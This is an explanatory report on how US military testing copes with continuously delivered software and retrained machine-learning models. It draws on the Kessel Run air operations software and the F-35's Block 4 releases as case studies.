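# Continuous software delivery and frozen-baseline testing of military machine learning

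## Frozen baselines and continuous software delivery: the two systems explained

Before a force depends on a weapon or computer system, military test and evaluation establishes whether it meets its specifications and whether troops can fight with it. The American procedure developed around aircraft, missiles and vehicles. Testers examine one fixed version, and officials then approve that version for production or use. Software teams, by contrast, release small changes every week, sometimes every day. Machine-learning models get their behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. They also change when developers retrain them because new data have arrived or an enemy has changed its equipment.

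Suppose a model that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video passes its test in March. In April its developers add pictures of vehicles under a new kind of camouflage netting, retrain the model and send the new version to the field. The March report contains an accuracy figure, a list of known weaknesses and a judgement that crews can work with the system, but these all describe the March version, which no unit is using any more.

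### What a test result covers

Engineers call a fixed, recorded version of a system a baseline, and they freeze it so that everyone knows which version a test result or certificate applies to. For a machine-learning system, the record has to include the model's weights (the numbers, often many millions, that training adjusts), the code that prepares each image, the confidence level above which the system reports a target, and the camera and computer it uses. A change to any of these may change the system's output.

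The March report can support only limited conclusions, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose the testers showed the model 1,000 images and it labelled 920 correctly. If those images are a fair sample of what the model will meet, its true accuracy is about 92%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. This estimate uses some of one model's answers to predict the rest of that model's answers, so it doesn't apply to a model with different weights.

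With ordinary software, an engineer can often narrow down what a change could affect. A change to a menu should leave the navigation code alone, and the team can check this by regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. Retraining a neural network can shift every weight at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours changed. Regression tests still help, but only for situations that the stored images cover. The April model could score 93% on the old images and still miss a vehicle, seen from an angle absent from the test set, that the March model would have caught. The March evidence still has some value because the two models probably share a design and most of their training data, so they will agree on a great deal, but the developers have to measure how much.

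### Contractor, developmental and operational tests

Several groups normally test a new system. The contractor tests its own product first. In developmental testing, engineers then look for faults and check that the system meets its specifications. Finally, in operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic combat conditions to learn whether it works for the mission. For the drone model, developmental testers might confirm the 92%. Operational testers might then discover that a tired crew ignores the alerts because too many are false, or that the radio link is too slow to deliver them in time.

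*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the Air Force's version of this sequence. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers. One that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes can be fielded. The committee thought this arrangement had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years. It also concluded that the arrangement was not designed for AI or software and fails when applied to them.

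The services' own test agencies run the operational tests, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees their work. Congress created the office in 1983 because members wanted a tester with no stake in the program. Until then, the officials responsible for buying weapons had also overseen their operational tests, and members had heard of equipment that reached troops after weak testing and then performed badly.

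The present law, section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, still reflects that worry. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent and must explain any removal to both Houses of Congress. The Director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and may advise on developmental testing but not run it. The Director must also send defense leaders and Congress an annual report by 31 January, according to the legal-summary site PolicyRisk. The office lost many of its staff in 2025.

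Section 4171 bars a major weapons program from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. Counsel Stack, another legal site, reproduces an older wording of this rule, which Congress reworded in 2011 but kept in force. According to PolicyRisk, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and tests based only on simulation or on reading documents do not count. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) may use a system before the production decision, but the Director must then report to Congress as soon as possible.

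This bar fits software badly because it takes effect at a production decision, when the government commits to buying many copies of something expensive. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and a program that changes every week never moves from small batches to large ones. Robert Behler, who directed the office from 2017 to 2021, did not expect software ever to reach a single finished point at which developers would hand it over to operational testers. He wanted testers to try capabilities in operational conditions during development, Federal News Network reported.

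### One code change in a release pipeline

Software teams release quickly through DevSecOps, in which developers, security staff and the people who run the system work as one team and share one automated release pipeline. A software factory is a military unit or program that builds and releases software through such a pipeline. One of the best known is Kessel Run, which fielded air operations software for the Air Force without a dedicated operational test.

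Take a small repair. A map display shows target coordinates in the wrong grid format, and a developer corrects a dozen lines of code.

1. The developer commits the change, which means saving it to a shared repository that keeps every earlier version.
2. A server builds the whole program afresh, without human help. It also produces a software bill of materials, an inventory of every component inside, borrowed open-source code included.
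3. Security tools scan the result. One looks for dangerous patterns in the source code, another compares the inventory with lists of known vulnerabilities, and a third probes the program while it runs.
4. Automated tests check single functions, then the way the parts fit together, then everything that worked before the change. A failure sends the repair back to the developer.
5. The team installs the new version in a staging environment, a close copy of the live system, where users try it and testers load it with traffic. It then goes live, often for a small group of users first.
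6. Monitoring tools track errors, delays and signs of intrusion, and complaints to the help desk join the developers' list of work.
7. If something goes wrong, operators roll back, reinstalling the previous version.

Control gates separate these phases, and at each gate someone decides whether the software may move on. Under the Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025), the development team can make this decision at the early gates, and a product owner, who speaks for the users, can make it at the later ones. On riskier programs, senior officials keep the decision to release or deploy.

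Written policy gives operational testers a role in this pipeline. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual from the operational test office, puts operational assessments before release and before delivery, and an operational test at deployment. Test plans must include realistic mission scenarios for each software release, and testers must confirm under realistic conditions that rollback works. When the development data are insufficient to judge combat performance, the test agencies must run an independent test.

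The difficulty is a shortage of time and people. A server can repeat thousands of automated checks overnight, while a test with trained crews, a range and a simulated enemy takes far longer to arrange. The same Department of Defense manual asks test agencies to embed their people in software teams only "as resources allow". A program that releases weekly will have a full record of automated results, but its operational test will probably have covered an earlier version.

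A retrained model can go through the same steps as the map repair. The commit is a new data set, the build is a training run, and the product is a file of weights. Scanners may catch tampering or malicious code in that file, but they cannot check whether the model recognises vehicles. Only step 4 tests that, using whatever images the team has stored.

Buying rules push programs towards this way of working. The Pentagon's DoD Instruction 5000.87 sets out the software acquisition pathway, a purchasing route that avoids the long sequence of milestones for hardware. Under the pathway's deadlines, quoted in the Department of Defense guidebook, a program must show that its software is viable for operational use within one year of first committing money to develop it, and must deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that. For applications, the first useful release must reach an operational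 environment within that first year, "including appropriate operational test". The guidebook acknowledges that this can be extremely hard, and suggests that programs unable to manage it consider another pathway. In a March 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software development. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Pentagon's chief information officer, restates that preference for all software acquisition.

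### The authority to operate

Before a system runs on a military network, a designated official must formally accept its cybersecurity risk, a decision called an authority to operate. The official follows the Department of Defense's risk management framework (*Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems*, 2022) and checks the system against a catalogue of security controls such as logins, encryption and patching. Under a traditional authority to operate, the developer must submit a new package of evidence for each significant update.

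Getting this authority takes long enough to cancel most of the time a fast pipeline saves. According to a playbook quoted in FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025), a first authority takes six months to three years and sometimes adds more than $1.5 million in costs per system. The playbook's contributors want the process changed, so their figures may lean towards the bad cases. But the Pentagon's own developmental testers agree that the process is slow. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, getting the authority is typically the longest step in developing and deploying software in many of the department's components.

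The remedy was a standing approval. Under a continuous authority to operate, new releases go live without separate authorization for as long as the pipeline and its monitoring meet set conditions. David McKeown, then the Pentagon's senior information security officer, set three of them in the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022):

- The authorizing official must be able to watch the system's security controls on a dashboard, as near to real time as feasible.
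- The system's defenders must be able to respond to attacks in real or near real time. Scanning and patching alone do not qualify.
- The team must build its software through an approved DevSecOps design, so that it can show where every component came from.

The official already responsible for the system applies for the approval jointly with the security chief of the service or agency, and the Pentagon's chief information security officer decides. The approval has no expiry date, but the Pentagon can withdraw it after a security incident, after poor monitoring results, or because its tolerance for risk has changed. If it does, the system keeps its ordinary authority to operate.

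McKeown's memorandum was partly an attempt to restore order. Jason Weiss, then the Pentagon's chief software officer, told reporters that the services had been using "continuous ATO" to mean different things, according to Federal News Network. Rise8's *History* is harsher, claiming that many organisations had won the freedom to deploy continuously "without doing the work". Rise8, which a former Air Force officer founded, sells help with such authorizations and so has an interest in saying this, though Weiss's complaint lends it some support.

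The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists the detailed requirements. An applicant needs an existing authority to operate with no findings rated "High" or worse, and a qualified outside party must carry out a penetration test (an agreed attempt to break in) within 90 days and then every year. The criteria also make a distinction that matters for weapons. If a factory builds software and runs it on its own platform, a single approval can cover both, but some factories build software for a different system. The Forge, a Navy software factory, builds for ships that each have their own authority to operate, and someone must agree on terms for passing software from the factory to the ships.

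### Changes since 2025

In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced an approval process called the Software Fast Track. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would use AI tools to radically shorten reviews that took months or years, and Arrington said in May that implementation would start in June.

A broader reform followed in September 2025, when the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Its five phases cover design, building, testing, connection to the network and daily operations. Its principles include automation, the reuse of one system's assessments for another, and a "constant ATO posture". Officials criticized the old framework for static checklists and assessments that captured a single moment. The construct does not seem to have fully replaced that framework, although Breaking Defense (2025)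 described it as a replacement. In July 2026 the department's *Library* of cybersecurity policy still listed both the risk management framework instruction and McKeown's memorandum.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, applies the same thinking to testing. Program teams are to treat tests, scans and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates". Operational testers must accept validated automated results and data from systems in use as evidence, provided these have "sufficient operational fidelity". Testers who judge fidelity strictly can still insist on crews and a realistic enemy, but if program offices press for a looser reading, a passed test script could replace both. The instruction does keep operational evaluation in realistic mission environments as a separate duty, and it requires periodic independent government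 tests of cyber defences because automation supplies only part of the evidence.

It also covers AI-written code, which is likely to increase the number of changes passing through every pipeline. A human must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). AI is also entering the approval process. On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a service meant to speed up accreditation of vendors' software, and it plans to add the most advanced commercial AI models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

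### Secure is a different finding from effective

Every approval in the last two sections concerns whether an attacker could use the software to get into the network, steal from it or disrupt it. An authority to operate, continuous or not, is no evidence that the software works in combat. If the April model sat on a well-defended server, with a complete inventory and a clean penetration test, its authority to operate would remain valid even if the model mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles.

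The operational test office states in its 2024 manual that the risk management framework supports the authority to operate and does not replace the procedures for operational testing. This is consistent with the evaluation criteria for continuous authority, which cover vulnerabilities, intrusions, staff training and the software supply chain. An applicant can meet all of these criteria without showing that the software helps anyone complete a mission.

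People easily confuse authorization with operational testing because both come before a system is fielded and because "authorized" sounds like "tested". When network approval took a year, it also gave operational testers a year to arrange a trial, whether or not they used it. Continuous authority removes that wait but does not trigger an operational test in its place. Supporters of fast delivery can fairly answer that the wait by itself protected nobody. In the meantime, soldiers had to work with the previous version, with all its known faults and unpatched security holes.

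### Retraining, deployed learning and drift

Talk of models that "keep changing" runs together three different things, and a test report fares differently under each.

Retraining produces new weights from new or changed data. Developers do it at their own site and then freeze the model until the next release, as with the April model. There is always a fielded version that testers could take away and examine, so each release can in principle have its own frozen baseline, but the obstacle is the cost of testing every one.

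A model that learns while deployed adjusts its own weights in use. A drone that learned from each flight would land with a different model from the one it took off with, and two drones with identical software on Monday would have different models by Friday. Testers could freeze a copy, but their report would describe a model that no aircraft still used. They would therefore have to evaluate the learning procedure and the limits on it.

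Drift is the decline in a model's performance as conditions change, even though its weights stay the same. The enemy might adopt new netting, snow might fall, or a unit might fit a different camera. A test report from March still accurately describes how the model did on the March images, but the model now does its job less well. The National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. It concluded that the Air Force cannot use AI safely and effectively without a cycle of monitoring, retraining and redeployment. Drift is the best technical argument against simply keeping the certified version.

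That cycle needs information that is hard to get in war. Aircraft and sensors have to record the model's input data and send it back in a usable form, and developers have to check the new model under both old and new conditions. Forward units often lack the bandwidth to send that data, so the committee expected some would have to retrain and retest models in the field. Each of those units could end up with its own baseline.

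Under the 2026 instruction, Pentagon components must test an AI capability against measurable benchmarks before deployment and monitor those benchmarks continuously in operation. This monitoring can quickly show that the incoming images have changed. But confirming that accuracy has fallen requires someone to find out what the images actually showed, which may happen late or not at all after a strike or a missed target.

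## Kessel Run: air operations software fielded without a dedicated operational test

An air operations center is the headquarters from which a commander runs an air campaign across a region. Its staff decide which aircraft will fly the next day, what each one will do, where it will refuel and what airspace it may use. Since 2017 an Air Force team, now the software factory Kessel Run, has been replacing the programs they use for this work, often releasing several changes a day. The center for the Middle East replaced its old planning system with the new software in November 2022. By the end of September 2025, the Air Force had not yet put that software through a dedicated operational test.

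Kessel Run's software is mostly ordinary software, so the case shows how program offices, testers and commanders behave when releases come quickly, but it provides no evidence about how a retrained model behaves.

### From a whiteboard to a software factory

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, visited the center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, saw airmen planning refuelling missions with magnetic pucks and marker pen on a whiteboard, and the commander's biggest worry was that someone would erase it. Col. Brian Beachkofski, who later commanded Kessel Run, described the visit in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

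The center's software had changed little since the 1990s. The Air Force set out requirements for a replacement, AOC 10.2, in 2006. Ten years later the contractor, Northrop Grumman, was three years behind schedule, the estimated development cost had risen from $374 million to $745 million, and no code had reached the field.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, provided $1 million for a tanker-planning tool called Jigsaw. Developers sat beside the planners in Qatar and had the tool in use in April 2017, four months after starting. By Beachkofski's figures, it cut an eight-hour job for six people to three hours. It also saved at least 400,000 pounds of fuel a week and let the center manage with one fewer tanker aircraft. A stop-work order halted AOC 10.2 in April 2017 as well. Beachkofski dates its cancellation to July 2017, while a budget document,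 the U.S. Air Force's *Air & Space Ops Center 10.2 RDT&E*, dates the formal end to 16 January 2018.

The Air Force then merged the Jigsaw team with a group modernizing targeting tools and the office that maintained the old system. It named the new unit Kessel Run, after a smuggling route in *Star Wars*, and the unit's lab opened in May 2018, according to the U.S. Air Force.

Kessel Run's main product is the Kessel Run All-Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), a set of about ten linked applications. Planners use Jigsaw to plan tanker missions and Slapshot to plan the others, while further applications help manage airspace and show commanders what forces they have. The suite is used to produce the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly and when, and the airspace control order, which sets out who may use which parts of the sky. A mistake in either order could leave a fighter without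 a tanker or put two flights in the same place.

Beachkofski reported that Kessel Run deployed code every 3.3 hours on average. A finished change took about eight hours to reach users, mostly because staff still had to burn it onto CDs to carry it to classified networks. Kessel Run maintained ten separate environments for different networks and allies, so the average may count one change several times. Even so, its pace was very different from that of AOC 10.2.

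### The Kabul evacuation

On 24 August 2021, a week before the deadline for leaving Afghanistan, the Slapshot software stopped loading while planners in Qatar were using it to schedule evacuation flights. Each aircraft needed a precise slot because air traffic control at Kabul was not used to so many.

Kessel Run had built the application for a normal day's traffic. Its developers knew it could not handle a large surge and had put off the necessary work until the following summer. The evacuation multiplied the number of missions by ten within days.

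A liaison officer in Qatar reported the fault at 2:49 a.m. Boston time. The response team started work at 4:03, and at 7:09 the developers joined and confirmed the cause. At 8:28 the applications crashed completely. Engineers cleared the files that had filled the disk, and by 9:07 they had doubled the computing capacity behind Slapshot. At 10:25 the developers released a feature that divided the missions into smaller groups, so the application had less to load at once. Users confirmed at 4:06 p.m. that the problem was over, just over 13 hours after the first report.

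This is Kessel Run's best evidence for putting developers and operators in one team. The team found the cause, added capacity and wrote a new feature in a day, during an emergency nobody had planned for. Beachkofski also credits the work with helping to save more than 123,000 people. That is a commander's claim about the unit's own work, and Beachkofski does not explain how planners coped during the outage, so it is hard to tell how much the airlift depended on the repair.

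The developers already knew about the weakness behind the outage, so they would have learned nothing new from a load test. But an outside tester could have reported it to the commanders who would have to use this software to manage an emergency, and the commanders might not have agreed to wait until the next summer.

### The 609th gives up its old system

The 609th Air Operations Center at Al Udeid switched off its Theater Battle Management Core System on 20 November 2022. According to AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, the center had never prepared and carried out its daily orders without that system. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software*, Col. Richard Lopez, who then led Kessel Run, said certain planning steps now took two or three hours instead of eight.

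Air Force testers had examined the software two months earlier in a two-day operational assessment, described in the fiscal 2022 *Air Operations Center* entry from the operational test office (DOT&E). The software produced an error-free air tasking order for a day of routine operations in the Middle East, which is evidence that it could do the job the 609th needed most days. But the assessment was too short to show how the system would behave near its peak load, the condition that had caused Slapshot to fail a year before. DOT&E also found that the software could not yet support all major combat scenarios.

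### Seven years of test reports

The Air Force calls the new software Block 20. It includes KRADOS and AppTX, which moves older applications to cloud computing. Block 20 is meant to replace software called Increment 10.1. The operational test office has covered both in its annual reports.

In fiscal 2019 DOT&E found that nobody had assessed Block 20's cyber defences, although an Air Force squadron had made a limited assessment of the Kessel Run lab. The following year the Air Force said it would hold a full operational test once Block 20 was capable enough to replace Increment 10.1. In August 2020 its testers staged a limited mock attack on the software factory. DOT&E reported disciplined defences and some risks, and asked for more testing.

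In its fiscal 2021 entry, *Air Operations Center–Weapon System (AOC-WS)*, DOT&E judged that Block 20 was unlikely to be ready for a full test before fiscal 2023. The entry also reports that the Air Force's test center held five operational test events in fiscal 2021, but it doesn't identify the software involved. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E wrote that no instance of Block 20 had yet had a dedicated test, so even if some of the five events covered Block 20, the office did not regard them as dedicated tests of it.

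In October 2021 the Air Force's acquisition chief moved both systems onto the software acquisition pathway and authorized them to enter its execution phase, in which teams build and release software. Pentagon policy required the operational test office to approve a test strategy before that phase, but it had not approved one for Block 20. The Air Force submitted a draft the next month, and the office returned it with critical comments. In June 2023 the Air Force sent a revision, which the office also returned. According to DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for fiscal 2023, one concern was how two Air Force test organizations would divide roles and authority. The office approved a strategy in September 2025, almost four years after the execution phase began.

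The office also asked, in fiscal 2022, for a test of the software supply chain, the route by which code reaches a center. That route includes borrowed components, unclassified development networks and the systems that distribute releases. An attacker who altered code along it could reach users without breaking into a center. The Air Force planned a test for fiscal 2024 but did not carry it out that year or the next.

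Testers visited centers that had Block 20 equipment, but a February 2025 visit to one produced no usable data on its vulnerabilities. DOT&E attributed this to operational constraints, system administration decisions and inadequate support from the program office.

In May 2025 the office issued an early fielding report on Block 20 that described the risks and the office's concerns about testing. The Air Force postponed the start of the first operational test from late 2025 to the first three months of 2026 because the system was not mature enough.

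### Mature enough to use, too immature to test

The Air Force gave that reason throughout. According to DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for fiscal 2024, the service intended to start operational testing once Block 20 could carry out the center's mission "across the entire spectrum of conflict", which includes a major war.

Waiting to run a full test makes some sense, because the test ties up a working center and its crews. In 2022, it would largely have confirmed that Block 20 could not yet handle a major war, which everyone involved already knew. The operational test office wrote that year that the released software could not support meaningful testing of major combat scenarios or a proper evaluation of maintenance and training.

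But the Air Force considered the software mature enough to replace the old system at a center running real missions every day, yet too immature for a dedicated test of that same work. Although the test for a major war could wait, the Air Force could have run a longer test of what crews in Qatar were already doing, including a simulated surge, much sooner.

In fiscal 2023, the operational test office called for annual independent tests of function and cyber defence at a center that used the old and new software together. The tests were meant to measure progress and tell commanders about the risks during the changeover. The office planned to publish a report after each assessment.

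A year later the office asked for less. It still wanted annual tests of Increment 10.1, but said that frequent observation by the Air Force's operational testers might be enough for Block 20. It did not expect to publish reports on those observations unless they found something exceptional. Such observation is close to the testing during development that Behler, the office's former director, had wanted. The office may also have settled for it because it could not get the test it had asked for.

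In fiscal 2023 and 2024, the testers watched five usability assessments run by the program office and saw Block 20 in use during a major exercise. The operational test office concluded that these observations did not provide enough data to judge whether the software was effective.

Supporters of continuous delivery often argue that data from live use can replace some formal testing. Good data could have partly made up for the lack of a dedicated operational test of Kessel Run's software, but the testers did not get it. Kessel Run monitors its applications, and Beachkofski said the team resolved problems in under two hours on average. Yet from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025, the operational test office kept asking the Air Force to collect and report figures on reliability, availability and maintenance for the center's software. Increment 10.1 could not record these figures, so the Air Force deferred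 the requirement to Block 20.

### What happened to the older software

Increment 10.1 is a useful comparison because the same program provides it to the same kind of user. It also moved to periodic updates after a large release in 2018. For each update, an Air Force test squadron assessed the risk and proposed how much testing to do, and the operational test office reviewed the proposal.

The table shows the results from fiscal 2022 onwards. "Effective" means users can accomplish the mission with the software, and "suitable" means they can install it, maintain it and keep it running. Release numbers give the year and month.

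| Release | Testing | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-10 | October 2021 | Effective and suitable | DOT&E, fiscal 2022 |
| 22-02 | Critical faults, which recurred at the first site after a repair | Effective with limitations; suitable | DOT&E, fiscal 2022 |
| 23-04 | April 2023 | Effective and suitable | DOT&E, fiscal 2023 |
| 23-08 | Needed extra testing, which ended in January 2024 | Effective; suitable with limitations | DOT&E, fiscal 2024 |
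| 24-03 | March and April 2024 | Effective and suitable | DOT&E, fiscal 2024 |
| 24-09 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Effective with limitations; not suitable | DOT&E, fiscal 2025 |
| 25-05 | May 2025, on schedule | Effective and suitable | DOT&E, fiscal 2025 |

In 2020 the Air Force fielded release 20-06 without the operational evaluation that the operational test office had required, because it considered the COVID-19 risk to test staff unacceptable. As of that year, the Air Force had run no operational cyber tests on any of the eight updates since October 2018. The findings from fiscal 2023 onwards are the Air Force's own, though the operational test office observed the tests. The Air Force fielded release 24-09 despite finding it unsuitable, so the people deciding whether to field a release had its test results, but a bad result did not necessarily stop it.

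Release 22-02 also supports Kessel Run's side of the argument. When the release's faults came back at the first site, the Air Force paused the test for two months to work on them, whereas Kessel Run got Slapshot working again in a day.

Speed explains why Block 20 did not get a test for every release. Increment 10.1 had between two and four updates in most years, and testing 24-09 took about six months. One deployment every 3.3 hours comes to more than 2,600 a year, and no test organization could test each of those the way 24-09 was tested.

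It does not explain why Block 20 had no dedicated test. The operational test office had asked for one test a year, on whatever version a center was using at the time. Kessel Run would have had to freeze that version for the length of the test. Freezing software has drawbacks, and a team should break the freeze in an emergency like Kabul, but the worst result of breaking it would be a spoiled test.

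The Space Force showed that this was feasible. Its Space C2 program, which provides software to track objects in orbit and command space operations, also began as a DevSecOps project, in 2019. For an operational evaluation in fiscal 2025, it kept a stable version before and throughout the test, according to DOT&E. This software was immature too, and the Space Force cut the scope of the test because no capability was fully developed. Testers still found that the main application, ATLAS, lacked the minimum functions needed to retire the old system. The Space Force made upgrades and held a trial period before accepting ATLAS for operations in September 2025, and it kept the old system running. Its cyber testing was weaker because it conducted an assessment under a plan that the operational test office had not approved.

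Speed probably mattered indirectly. Each update to Increment 10.1 had a number, a delivery date and a fielding decision, which gave officials an obvious point at which they had to ask about testing, whereas Block 20 arrived in small pieces and had no such point. Its program office had planned a series of larger deliveries but changed that approach in late fiscal 2022 without setting new milestones. Three years later, the operational test office was still asking for a roadmap showing when the software would be ready to test. The dispute over the strategy also remained unresolved, and the acquisition chief let the program proceed without one. Together, these conditions meant the test could slip from year to year without anyone deciding to cancel it.

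### Kessel Run in 2026

Kessel Run still exists, but its software has spread more slowly than planned. In 2022 the program expected to deliver a mature version for eight more centers by late fiscal 2024. At the start of 2026, Increment 10.1 was still the standard fielded system, although KRADOS had begun to reach other centers.

To fill the gap, the Air Force turned to C2Core Air, a planning suite from the contractor Parsons that builds on the toolkit the 609th had given up when it adopted KRADOS. The Air Force planned to deploy it across the centers in fiscal 2026 for use until Block 20 was ready. Parsons' *C2Core* product page says that many centers were already using the suite after its approval for the Increment 10.1 baseline in autumn 2024. The operational test office, however, listed the suite's testing as part of that baseline for early 2026. If the company's account is right, centers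 were relying on this ordinary vendor's product before that test as well.

On 18 February 2026 Kessel Run announced a program for a "next-generation" air operations center. DefenseScoop's *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers* reported that Kessel Run wants AI and machine learning to speed up decisions, better ways of combining data, stronger cyber defences and cloud-based software. The announcement does not mention Block 20, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* inferred that the two may be separate. The schedule called for a final request for proposals in November 2026 and a contract in June 2027, shortly before the existing contract for maintaining and modernizing the centers expires.

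## The F-35: frequent software releases on a combat aircraft

The F-35 is a single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for 19 other countries. Its pilots rely on software to combine readings from the radar and other sensors into one picture, so a bad release can break functions that previously worked. In 2018 the program began upgrading this software in small, regular releases. They came far less often than Kessel Run's, but each had a number, a due date and assigned test pilots, so there is a good record of how well testing worked on a faster schedule.

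### A release every six months

When the F-35's original development phase ended in April 2018, the aircraft had 941 open faults, 102 of them in Category 1, the most serious class. The next phase, Block 4, had to fix faults while adding weapons, radar improvements and electronic warfare equipment. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all its users, chose a method called Continuous Capability Development and Delivery. Squadrons would get an update every six months instead of a large one about once a year, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon's weapons tester has concerns about the F-35's new software development* (2020). Each release would go through four builds, giving Lockheed time to write, test, fix and retest the code, according to Defense News' *F-35 program not moving quick enough to get software out on time* (2021).

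Under this plan, a pilot flying with a known fault could expect a repair months sooner. The process delivered some valuable features early, including an automatic system that steers the aircraft away when it is about to hit the ground. But the carrier version of the jet missed that release because the program moved on to the next release before testers had finished.

In fiscal 2020, DOT&E reported that developmental and operational testers had only seven days after flight testing ended to assess the release and make a recommendation on production. Other teams then finished the mission planning software, maintenance data and simulator updates that go with the flight software, and the program sent everything to the squadrons as one package. The complete package got little or no testing before it was in service, and testers and squadrons then found significant problems.

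The program fielded a version of release 30R04 after six months and four builds, and combat units found multiple faults in it. The final version took 12 builds and about 13 months, and squadrons received it in July 2020. Operational testers kept flying that version and found eight more faults, two of them Category 1. DOT&E also noticed that changes meant to add or repair one function often disrupted another.

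Later releases also needed more builds than planned, as DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* entry for fiscal 2025 records.

| Release | Builds planned | Builds needed | First test flight to fielding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | About 13 months | Final version fielded July 2020 |
| 30R05 | 4 | At least 7 | – | Never fielded |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | Fielded September 2021, five months late |
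| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | Fielded May 2022, on time but without all planned capabilities |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months | Not fielded by the end of September 2025 |

DOT&E stressed that the total number of open faults had barely changed by October 2020, when it stood at 871. But Category 1 faults had fallen from 102 to 10. The frequent releases probably contributed to this drop, although the totals don't show how many faults engineers repaired and how many were moved to a lower category.

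### Twelve months instead of six

The program office lengthened the cycle to 12 months, starting with the first flight tests of 30R08 in December 2021. DOT&E (2024) concluded that the six-month timetable had been neither achievable nor sustainable, and that trying to keep to it had delayed new capabilities compared with the program's original schedule.

30R08 still had serious problems after the extra time. In February 2024 the operational test team issued a "stop test" order, citing two Category 1 faults and poor stability, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* entry for fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025 the team wrote 17 more fault reports, six of them Category 1. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. A dedicated operational test did not begin until September 2025.

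The testers objected to 30R08 and the program did not field it, so operational testing still worked as a check here, unlike at Kessel Run. But the delay left squadrons, whose last release had come in May 2022, with no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. That is a long time for a front-line fighter to go without improvements, though it's hard to blame the testers when the software they received kept failing.

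The trouble arose partly because the program had sped up its releases without first building the tests to match. It had planned to rely more on simulation, above all on the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly a simulated F-35 against more modern air defences than any test range can reproduce. Each release needs its own aircraft model in the simulator, and officials must check that the model behaves like the real jet. But the simulator was years late and hosted its first official trials only in 2023, using older software. The program planned to have an accredited model of 30R08 in early fiscal 2027, about five years after that release first flew. In the meantime, Lockheed and the testers had to find faults in flight, fix them and fly again.

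Cyber testers also fell behind. DOT&E warned in fiscal 2024 that frequent releases were straining them, and that squadrons would receive software without full cyber testing until the Pentagon had more testers. The next year the F-35 team lost staff and ran only three of nine planned cyber tests.

### Technical Refresh 3

Many Block 4 features need more computing power than the older jets have, so Technical Refresh 3 (TR-3) adds a new main computer, more memory and new cockpit displays. For the first TR-3 software, Lockheed planned to move the functions of 30R07 onto the new computers without adding new ones, and to start delivering TR-3 jets in July 2023.

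The software did not work properly on the new hardware. For a year, the services refused to accept the jets, and Lockheed parked them. Release 30R07 was already in service on the older computers, but that did not show that the same functions would work on the new ones.

In April 2024, Lt. Gen. Mike Schmidt, then head of the F-35 program, told Congress that new jets would spend another year with early software that lacked full combat capability (Breaking Defense, 2024). Deliveries resumed that July with a reduced version of the software. To make it stable, the program had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. Pilots could train with it, and the program office told Janes that a later build was "robust" but not yet ready for combat. The Pentagon withheld $5 million per jet until the aircraft could fly in combat, according to *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting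 delivery pause* (Losey, 2024).

The program office then said it was working to deliver combat capability in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. In June 2025, a Lockheed executive said the company believed the software was stable enough and that only one combat capability remained to be validated (Breaking Defense, 2025).

By the end of September the services had received 158 TR-3 jets, and DOT&E reported that none was combat-capable. The TR-3 configuration also had not been through a dedicated operational test. The program office had designated the first two TR-3 software versions as unsuitable for such a test, so DOT&E expected to begin testing with the third, 40R03.

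These jets made up about a fifth of the American F-35 fleet. The military aviation site The Aviationist (2026) pointed out that more than 650 older aircraft were unaffected, and that F-35s had since been used extensively in the 2026 operations against Iran.

Lt. Gen. Gregory Masiello, who took over the program in July 2025, largely accepted the diagnosis. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (Masiello, 2026), he told senators that the software's complexity had for years "outpaced available integration and test capacity". He promised more capacity and a move to "predictable, time-based capability delivery". But the 2018 plan was also time-based, so the new plan's success will probably depend on whether the extra laboratories, aircraft and testers arrive.

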